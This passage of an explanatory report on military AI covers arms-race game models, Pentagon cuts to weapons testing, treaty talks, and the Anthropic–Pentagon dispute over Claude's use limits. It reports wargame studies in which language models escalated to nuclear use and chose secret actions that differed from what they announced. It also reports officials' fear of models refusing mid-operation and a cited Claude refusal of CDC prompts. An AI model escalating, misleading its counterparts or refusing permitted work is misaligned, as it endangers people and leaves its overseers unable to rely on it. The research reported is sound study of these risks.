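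The model treats the choice as a single event, whereas real rivals keep fielding new systems. If they play the first version of the game repeatedly, and each state stops testing for good once the other has rushed, a state that rushes gains one point immediately and loses one in every later round. Each state therefore does better to keep testing if the chance of another round is always above one-half. This deters rushing only if each state can find out whether the other has tested.

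The model also omits civilian deaths from both states' payoffs and reduces many degrees of testing to two. The 4 points for rushing alone are largely a guess, because nobody knows the real payoffs. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, described much uncertainty about how advances in AI will shape national power.

### Evidence that competition lowers standards

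In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar game in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

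The results supported neither of the researchers' two predictions: that players would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns. They found that when players were level with their opponent and had just played safe, their odds of making an unsafe choice next were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who fell behind also took more risks, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

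These findings fit the security dilemma, but the researchers had not predicted them, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment. The players were also individuals in a short game, without testers, lawyers or generals to restrain them.

Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, as a case of skipped tests. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 US service members. Under schedule pressure, its managers had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline, so the case is evidence that haste can weaken testing, but not that foreign competition caused the haste.

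Officials themselves have made the connection with foreign competition. The Department of War (2026), a name the Department of Defense has also used since September 2025, issued an AI strategy in January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI that does not fully do what people intend). He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. The strategy also calls for the department to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, which would leave little time for trials.

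The White House memorandum of June 2026 put more emphasis on assurance, but War on the Rocks points out that it named no office and directed no money to provide it. These documents are good evidence that officials use the race to justify fewer checks, but they don't show that any particular weapon has become less reliable as a result.

The argument also persuades some Americans. In a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 US adults, 39 percent supported developing AI weapons, but support rose to 53 percent if another country was developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Gallup did not ask whether those weapons should go through fewer tests.

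### Is it an arms race?

Scharre argues that "arms race" is the wrong term because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, a comparison that draws partly on Horowitz's work. One standard definition of an arms race also requires rivals' total military spending to grow by more than 10 percent a year, compared with a usual 4 to 5 percent. US military spending on AI research and development was an estimated $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent. Even if that amount doubled in a year, total spending would rise by only about 1 percent. Scharre also described an "adoption competition" in the interview, in which the advantage goes to the organisation that learns to use the technology best.

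Those figures settle the argument about the term, but not whether rivalry lowers safety standards, because a state can cut its testing without spending more on weapons and may even save money by doing so. Scharre accepts this and warns that believing in a race could itself cause a "race to the bottom" on safety.

Armed forces have their own reasons to resist lowering safety standards, since a drone that crashes or attacks its own side is of little use to them. CNAS (2026) argues that militaries will want rules for AI because they want weapons that work as intended, and that slow bureaucracies and purchasing procedures delay adoption more than ethics does. If so, cutting tests would save less time than supporters expect.

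But *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that the security dilemma can weaken this incentive, because a state that feels threatened may be less willing to test thoroughly. Militaries also tolerate accidents that most employers would not. Scharre notes that accidents unrelated to war killed over 5,000 US service members from 2006 to 2020, nearly 32 percent of all who died in that period.

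States have the least incentive to make a weapon safe when other people would suffer the harm. CNAS compares two cyber weapons that spread far beyond their targets. Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian centrifuges, reached computers in 150 countries by 2010, but its designers had built in safeguards that kept it from damaging them. Russia's NotPetya, which had no such safeguards, spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017 and caused $10 billion in damage. Competition is therefore more likely to erode tests that protect civilians and other countries than tests of whether a weapon hits its target.

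### Escalation at machine speed

Well-tested systems could still start or widen a war if they reacted to each other faster than people could follow. Suppose two navies' automated systems each answer a hostile act with a slightly stronger one. If each response takes five seconds, ten responses take 50 seconds. If officers took 30 minutes over each response, ten would take five hours, leaving the two governments time to talk.

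In financial markets, automated trading has contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices plunge within minutes. Regulators now require "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast. Scharre points out that no regulator can impose such a rule on rival states.

A state can still build in its own safeguard against automatic escalation. For example, it could let a ship's defences fire automatically at incoming missiles but require an officer's order to attack the ship or base that launched them. This would leave the crew almost as well protected and stop the automatic systems from widening the fight. Limiting the number of automatic shots would be riskier, because an enemy could use up the limit with decoys.

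### What language models do in simulated crises

AI can also affect a crisis through the advice it gives. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that US forces used AI to help prioritise targets and plan strikes in the war on Iran, where they struck more than 13,000 targets. Researchers have therefore tested how language models behave when they play or advise national leaders.

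In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4, make decisions for rival countries while another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are now several generations old.

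In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which two AI models played the leaders of fictional nuclear powers. The models were drawn from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew that it was unintended.

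At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear strike. Opponents backed down after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always with a deadline approaching. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. Testing GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have made it seem much more restrained than it was.

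Payne acknowledges that the games were artificial. The models played to win, and nobody ran the same games with human players. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used simpler questions on a much larger scale. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, for the escalation scenarios, whether the text mentioned a threat to that country's survival. They ran each version five times on each of eight models, producing about 380,000 answers.

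In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended either threatening or using them in 8 to 23 percent, depending on the model. On average, the models gave such advice in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual nuclear policies.

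The gap between Payne's 95 percent and Jensen's 2 percent is smaller than it looks. Payne counted any game in which either side used nuclear weapons, and games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of 31-decision games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the models and the tests, since Payne's models faced an opponent that also escalated, while Jensen's answered one question at a time.

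The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A staff officer would see this disagreement only by asking the same question several times, and even consistent answers can be bad.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that no government is likely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, and considers arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues also oppose using language models to make nuclear decisions, and they worry that a model could influence leaders by shaping the options they see. Neither Jensen's experiment nor Payne's measured how much such advice changes people's decisions.

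### What states have agreed

The clearest promises concern nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some form of this promise. But a leader who approves a launch in two minutes on an AI's advice would arguably still be keeping the promise.

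Promises about other military AI are broader and weaker. In November 2023 the US government published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and a year later 58 states had endorsed it. It calls for measures such as legal reviews, testing and the ability to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. It isn't legally binding, and Russia and China did not endorse it.

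The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have tried to bring in more countries. China endorsed the first summit's call to action in 2023 but not the second summit's more detailed blueprint in 2024. In September 2025, an expert commission advising REAIM recommended a permanent international dialogue and a rule that AI must never be able to authorise a nuclear strike. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* is pessimistic about such proposals, partly because of Hegseth's January strategy.

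The main talks on a treaty take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons there informally in 2014 and set up a formal group of experts in 2017. The group works by consensus, so a few states can block a decision that most want. At the midpoint of the November 2026 conference in Geneva, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), made during the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

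At the conference, the convention's 128 member states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). They did agree on 21 November to start developing international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text, but governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

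Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in the 1990s. This would let them adopt strict rules without American or Russian consent, but the rules would not bind either country. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine treaty.

### Which limits another state could check

A state has less reason to rush if it can see that its rival is keeping to a limit. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors for a Cold War treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. Software gives off no such signal, and two drones may differ only in a setting that lets one of them select its own targets. The owner can change that setting minutes after the inspectors leave.

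Limits on hardware and visible behaviour are easier to check than limits on software. Inspectors who were shown a drone's code could confirm which version it was running on the day of the inspection, but researchers cannot yet read a neural network well enough to predict everything it will do. Few armed forces would agree to such an inspection, because inspectors might also learn how to fool the system.

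| Limit | How a rival could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every armed drone must have a radio link to an operator | Inspect drones for an antenna and modem | The software may attack without using the link |
| A drone may search for targets only for a short time | Measure its battery or fuel tank | The owner can fit a larger one later |
| Drone boats must keep a set distance from the other side's ships | Track them by radar | Jamming or a faulty sensor may make a violation look deliberate |
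| No weapon may select people as targets | Examine wreckage and videos of attacks | The evidence comes after people have died |
| A person must decide on any nuclear launch | Very little is visible from outside | Each side has to trust the other's account |

Inspectors could open a random sample of drones instead of every one. If 5 percent of a large stock had no radio link, a sample of 59 would give them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such drone. The owner would have to declare where all its drones were and let the inspectors choose which to open.

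Wreckage has already provided some evidence of this kind, including the lack of modems in Russia's V2U drones and the target information on the unencrypted computer from Zaporizhzhia. Encryption would have hidden the target information, but examiners could still have seen that the drones had no modems.

Rules for visible behaviour also have a precedent in the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent dangerous manoeuvres by their ships and aircraft at sea. A similar agreement on drone boats could work without either side revealing its software, and would reduce the risk that two automated patrols provoke each other.

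Testing is harder to verify, because a state could show observers one version of a drone and field another. Scharre still proposes that states share some information about their testing procedures, and suggests that spending money on testing would be a more convincing signal than a statement. A government could publish how many trials each type of weapon must pass and in what conditions, and invite foreign officers to watch some of them. It could keep the results secret, since an enemy could exploit a list of the conditions in which the weapon fails.

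## How is the balance struck when speed, testing and ethics conflict?

A state that can't check its rivals' testing still has to decide how much of its own to do. In a hypothetical case, an army has an attack drone that fails in 4 percent of engagements, and six more months of testing would cut that to 1 percent. The army expects 500 engagements once the drone enters service, so the extra testing would reduce failures from 20 to 5. But during those six months the army would lose 12 armoured vehicles, two a month, that the drone could have saved.

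Let F be the harm from one failure and L the harm from one lost vehicle. Waiting does at least as much good as harm if

15F ≥ 12L, which means F ≥ 0.8L

Delay is therefore worthwhile if a failure is at least 0.8 times as bad as a lost vehicle. The army should deploy the drone now if it usually fails by crashing in an empty field, but wait if it usually fails by hitting friendly vehicles. Modest changes to the figures can reverse the answer.

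| Change to the example | Failures that testing avoids | Vehicles lost during the delay | Delay pays if a failure is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 12 | 0.8 times as bad as a lost vehicle |
| Only 200 engagements | 6 | 12 | 2 times as bad |
| Testing cuts the failure rate only to 3 percent | 5 | 12 | 2.4 times as bad |
| With early release, engineers would cut the rate to 1 percent after 100 engagements | 3 | 12 | 4 times as bad |
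| Testing stops after two months, at a failure rate of 2 percent | 10 | 4 | 0.4 times as bad |

The last row matters because testers usually find the most common faults first. If the first two months of testing avoid ten failures, the other four months avoid only five more, and eight vehicles are lost during those four months. If a failure is as bad as a lost vehicle, six months of testing is better than none, but two months is better still.

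Nobody knows these figures in advance. Four failures in 100 trials are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 10 percent. The number of vehicles the drone would save is also a guess, and it may come from the people who want to sell or buy the drone.

### What the sum leaves out

Some legal duties can't be traded against military losses. An indiscriminate weapon is unlawful however many vehicles it would save. An ordinary risk of malfunction doesn't make a weapon unlawful, so an army can weigh that risk against its losses when deciding how many crashes and misses to tolerate. But those losses don't justify skipping the trials that show whether a drone can tell a tank from a bus.

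The sum also combines harms to different people. The crews of the armoured vehicles serve the government that makes the decision. Villagers under the drone's flight path may suffer most from its failures, and they have no say in the decision.

An early release can lose the time it gained if crews stop trusting the system. If two of the first drones hit friendly trucks, crews may leave the rest unused long after engineers have fixed the fault. Drones that share a fault can also fail together, so all twenty failures could come on one foggy morning.

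One argument for speed is that field use can reveal problems that testing misses. For example, the enemy may invent a decoy that no tester thought of, and six months on a test range would not reveal it. In the table, early release causes only three more failures than waiting if engineers fix the main fault after 100 engagements. But they can fix it only if they find out what went wrong, and a drone that explodes on its target often destroys the evidence.

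### Between fielding and waiting

An army can often release a system for some missions and hold it back from others. Suppose 300 of the 500 engagements are over open farmland, where the drone fails 1 percent of the time, and 200 are near villages, where it fails 8.5 percent of the time. Its overall failure rate is still 4 percent. The army could use it over farmland immediately and test it for another six months near villages. If testing cut the failure rate there to 1 percent, the drone would fail five times in all, the same as with a full delay. The army would lose about five vehicles instead of 12, assuming losses are spread in the same proportion as the engagements.

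That result is so good because the example assumes that testers know which conditions are difficult and that crews respect the limit. An enemy who notices the limit can also move its tanks into the villages.

Staged release limits the damage from undiscovered faults. One unit might receive the first ten drones, and others would get them only if no more than two of the first 100 engagements failed. A drone that fails 1 percent of the time would pass this check 92 percent of the time, while one that fails 10 percent of the time would almost never pass. But a drone that fails 4 percent of the time would still pass about 23 percent of the time, so the check is much better at catching very bad drones than mediocre ones. The stages also need to cover different seasons and opponents.

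A force can also start with defensive uses, such as intercepting drones over open water, though these can still cause harm. The Patriot missile system was defending troops when it shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

To keep a deployment reversible, the army needs a stored copy of the previous software, a manual mode, and enough pilots who still know how to use it. An army that dismisses its drone pilots as soon as the software arrives commits itself much more than the software requires. Approval could also expire after six months unless someone presents new results, so that the deployment would end by default.

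### Cheap drones and tolerance of risk

Recent American decisions have mostly favoured speed. In a July 2025 memorandum on drones, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". He told the armed services to treat small drones more like ammunition than aircraft and gave commanders more power to buy them. He argued that adversaries were making millions of cheap drones a year and that American units had too few even to train with.

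This is sensible for an unarmed scout drone. Little is lost if it crashes, so F is small and waiting is seldom worthwhile. But a low price doesn't always mean that a failure will do little harm. A $2,000 drone carrying a grenade can kill friendly soldiers just as an expensive missile can, so the tolerance for risk should depend on what the drone carries and who is nearby, not on its price.

The memorandum could increase or reduce the available test evidence. Units that fly drones every day will soon have flown more often, and in more kinds of weather, than any central test programme. But if each unit uses its own definition of failure, or records only the flights that went well, nobody can combine the results.

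Officials have since applied similar reasoning to AI in general. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". The January 2026 strategy lets a Barrier Removal Board waive requirements. A requirement to test in winter is a barrier in one sense, but if it is waived, officials don't learn what the winter trials would have revealed.

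### Fewer independent testers

Hegseth's May 2025 order cut the operational test office's staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He cited an internal review that had found redundant work, and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services have their own test organisations, so trials would continue.

The Pentagon loses some scrutiny from people who don't answer to the service that wants the weapon. An independent tester can ask why every tank in a trial stood in the open, or why a report left out three aborted flights. With half the staff, the testing office can ask fewer such questions. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected at the time that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

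The Pentagon also knows how much it saves in salaries by employing fewer testers, but not how many faults the missing testers would have found. If one of those faults surfaces in battle years later, perhaps nobody will connect it with a staffing decision made in 2025.

Congress has moved partly in the other direction with the testing provisions in sections 212, 217 and 218 of the negotiated defence bill. The bill's test repository could preserve evidence that would otherwise disappear when a programme ends. For example, a team building a new drone could look up which kinds of smoke had blocked the view of an older drone with the same camera. Published annual reports from the operational test office would let outsiders see which systems had trouble. Deputy directors could help the office use its remaining staff well, but they can't replace the testers who left.

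The bill's alternative test pathway is harder to judge because its effect will depend on the detailed rules. It could split one large trial into many small ones and test each new version as it appears, which would suit software that changes monthly. But it could also let a programme substitute its supplier's results for independent ones, which would save time by removing independent evidence.

### From Replicator to Autonomous Warfare Command

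In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Hicks wanted them to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. By the deadline the Pentagon had received hundreds. Press reports attributed the shortfall to unreliable systems, high prices, and the difficulty of finding software that could control drones from different makers.

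The Pentagon moved Replicator's work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which it placed under Special Operations Command. That command is used to buying equipment quickly in small batches and trying it out. This can produce useful evidence, but the command's operators are unusually skilled, so a drone that works for them may fail with an ordinary infantry platoon. Delivered drones counted towards Replicator's target whether or not they worked, so the target produced no test evidence.

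More reorganisation followed in 2026. In July, Hegseth ordered a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September, he announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters under a four-star officer. He argued that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

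The team setting up the command calls itself Project Agincourt, after the English victory of 1415. Hegseth described the longbow used there as a new technology that beat an army in old-fashioned armour. But English archers had already used it to great effect at Crécy in 1346, so by Agincourt their commanders had 69 more years of experience with it. The battle is therefore better evidence for mastering a cheap weapon than for rushing one into service.

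Vincent reports that Project Agincourt plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command operating by 1 October. It also plans to consult Congress by the end of December on giving the command its own powers to buy equipment. The project's leaders wrote that the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. None of the milestones Vincent reports concerns testing.

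A single command could improve the evidence by setting one definition of failure for every service, running joint trials of drones that have to work together, and collecting reports from all their users. But a general who buys the drones, uses them and has to show quick results would have a strong reason to accept a favourable test. Independent testers would therefore become more important at a time when the Pentagon has fewer of them.

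### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, recently came into conflict over these choices. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. With those terms in place, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

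In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its own staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services, requiring each to include "any lawful use" language. Defense One (2026) quotes the accompanying passage on "responsible AI", in which he promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and ruled out models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers.

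The phrase "any lawful use" is less restrictive than it may seem, because the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, including their tests and senior reviews, are largely policy and not law. A supplier that agrees to it therefore accepts uses that current policy restricts but future policy might allow. The phrase doesn't itself approve those uses, and while the rules remain in force, officials would still have to apply them before making Claude part of an autonomous weapon.

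### The case for each side

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He told Michael in January that the company based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the military's operational expertise. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans' rights enough. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

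The government mainly answered that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights. A company can warn about its product, but it wasn't elected and isn't accountable for a lost battle. If ten suppliers each kept their own prohibitions, an officer planning an operation might have to check ten contracts. On surveillance, the government could add that Congress should close any gaps in the law.

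Officials also had their own argument about reliability. Michael feared that a model might stop working, or behave differently, in the middle of an operation. He said Anthropic executives had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. He also cited an executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses media reports in the court record to identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

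Anthropic feared that the model would act when it shouldn't, for example by choosing the wrong target, while the Pentagon feared that it would refuse when troops needed it. There was some precedent for refusals, since in 2025 a commercial version of Claude had rejected some prompts from the US public health agency, the CDC. But the limits on using the Pentagon's version were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither see nor block the prompts sent to it.

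Evaluators could have narrowed this part of the disagreement by giving Claude a few thousand realistic planning tasks and counting its harmful errors and unwanted refusals. No public figure for either appears to have emerged from the dispute for the uses at issue. Even an excellent result would not have settled the questions of surveillance and who should decide.

### From deadline to ban

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. According to an account that the government did not dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he insisted that no supplier could have a veto, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats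 were hard to reconcile, because the second would have treated Claude as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He then issued formal designations under two laws, which Anthropic received on 4 March. A day later the Pentagon's chief information officer told its organisations to remove Claude within 180 days.

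The two sides were still talking on the morning of 4 March, when Michael emailed Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with strong hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Anthropic's supporters see this as proof that officials never really feared the company. Officials may instead have valued its technology but not wanted to depend on it in combat, though that doesn't explain why they needed such a broad ban.

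In court, the government's lawyers later described narrower measures than Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they said that one of the designations did not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They said contractors could also use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a Pentagon system unless the department separately told them not to.

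Removing Claude also made some of the Pentagon's test evidence less useful. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies had evaluated each version on prompts that imitated real tasks before it entered service. Testers can learn little from those results about how a replacement behaves, so they have to start again, and staff have to learn the replacement's weaknesses.

### What other companies accepted

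Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and a principle of human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Pentagon already reflected both principles in its law and policy. In a memo to employees, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater".

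The important difference is who can change a limit. A limit tied to the government's current policy may change when the policy does, depending on the contract's wording, which leaves the decision with officials who answer to voters. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would stay in place until it agreed to lift them, so that the people who know the model best would decide. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If so, they may have trusted the existing rules, wanted the business, or both.

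### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts in March because each designation rested on a different law. The first decisions, on what should happen while the cases continued, reached opposite results. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures before her on 26 March. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, she described the case as part of "an important public debate".

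On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed possible financial harm to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The final rulings also had opposite outcomes.

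| | Judge Lin, San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 procurement law, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working as needed |
| Was Anthropic such a risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
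| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish the company's criticism, which violated its right to free speech | Because the company refused an essential contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, the company should have had a hearing first | Yes, urgency justified a hearing afterwards |

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but found that the measures went far beyond declining to buy. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude on military systems. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its only remaining argument was that officials could not trust the company, and Lin found that they distrusted it largely because it had criticized them. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

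The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the technology itself justified more deference. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted in the ruling that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic cannot alter a version already in use, but it trains each new one, and the Pentagon must eventually replace old versions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

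The majority also held that the president and the defense secretary were the ones to decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive or subversive acts, partly because the law lists it beside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or become a security threat.

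Outside commentators also saw merit on both sides. Lawfare accepted early on that Claude raised real concerns about depending on a supplier, but considered the designation legally weak. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agreed with Lin that national security shouldn't end judicial review, but thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

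Both outcomes could affect what suppliers tell the Pentagon. If a company risks exclusion for insisting that its model isn't ready for a task, it may keep quiet about the model's faults, and testers would lose a useful source of warnings. But a company that can forbid a use on its own judgment doesn't have to prove the fault to anyone. A contract could reduce both problems by requiring the supplier to disclose known failures and independent testers to check them, with a named official, rather than the supplier, deciding whether the use goes ahead.

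### Where the dispute stands

The ban on Claude in the Pentagon's supply chain remains in force under the 2018 law, despite Anthropic's victory in San Francisco. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

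The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy Claude, but it would need another legal basis for making its contractors drop Claude. If the September ruling stands, any supplier that wants to limit how the military uses its AI will have to consider the risk of being excluded too.
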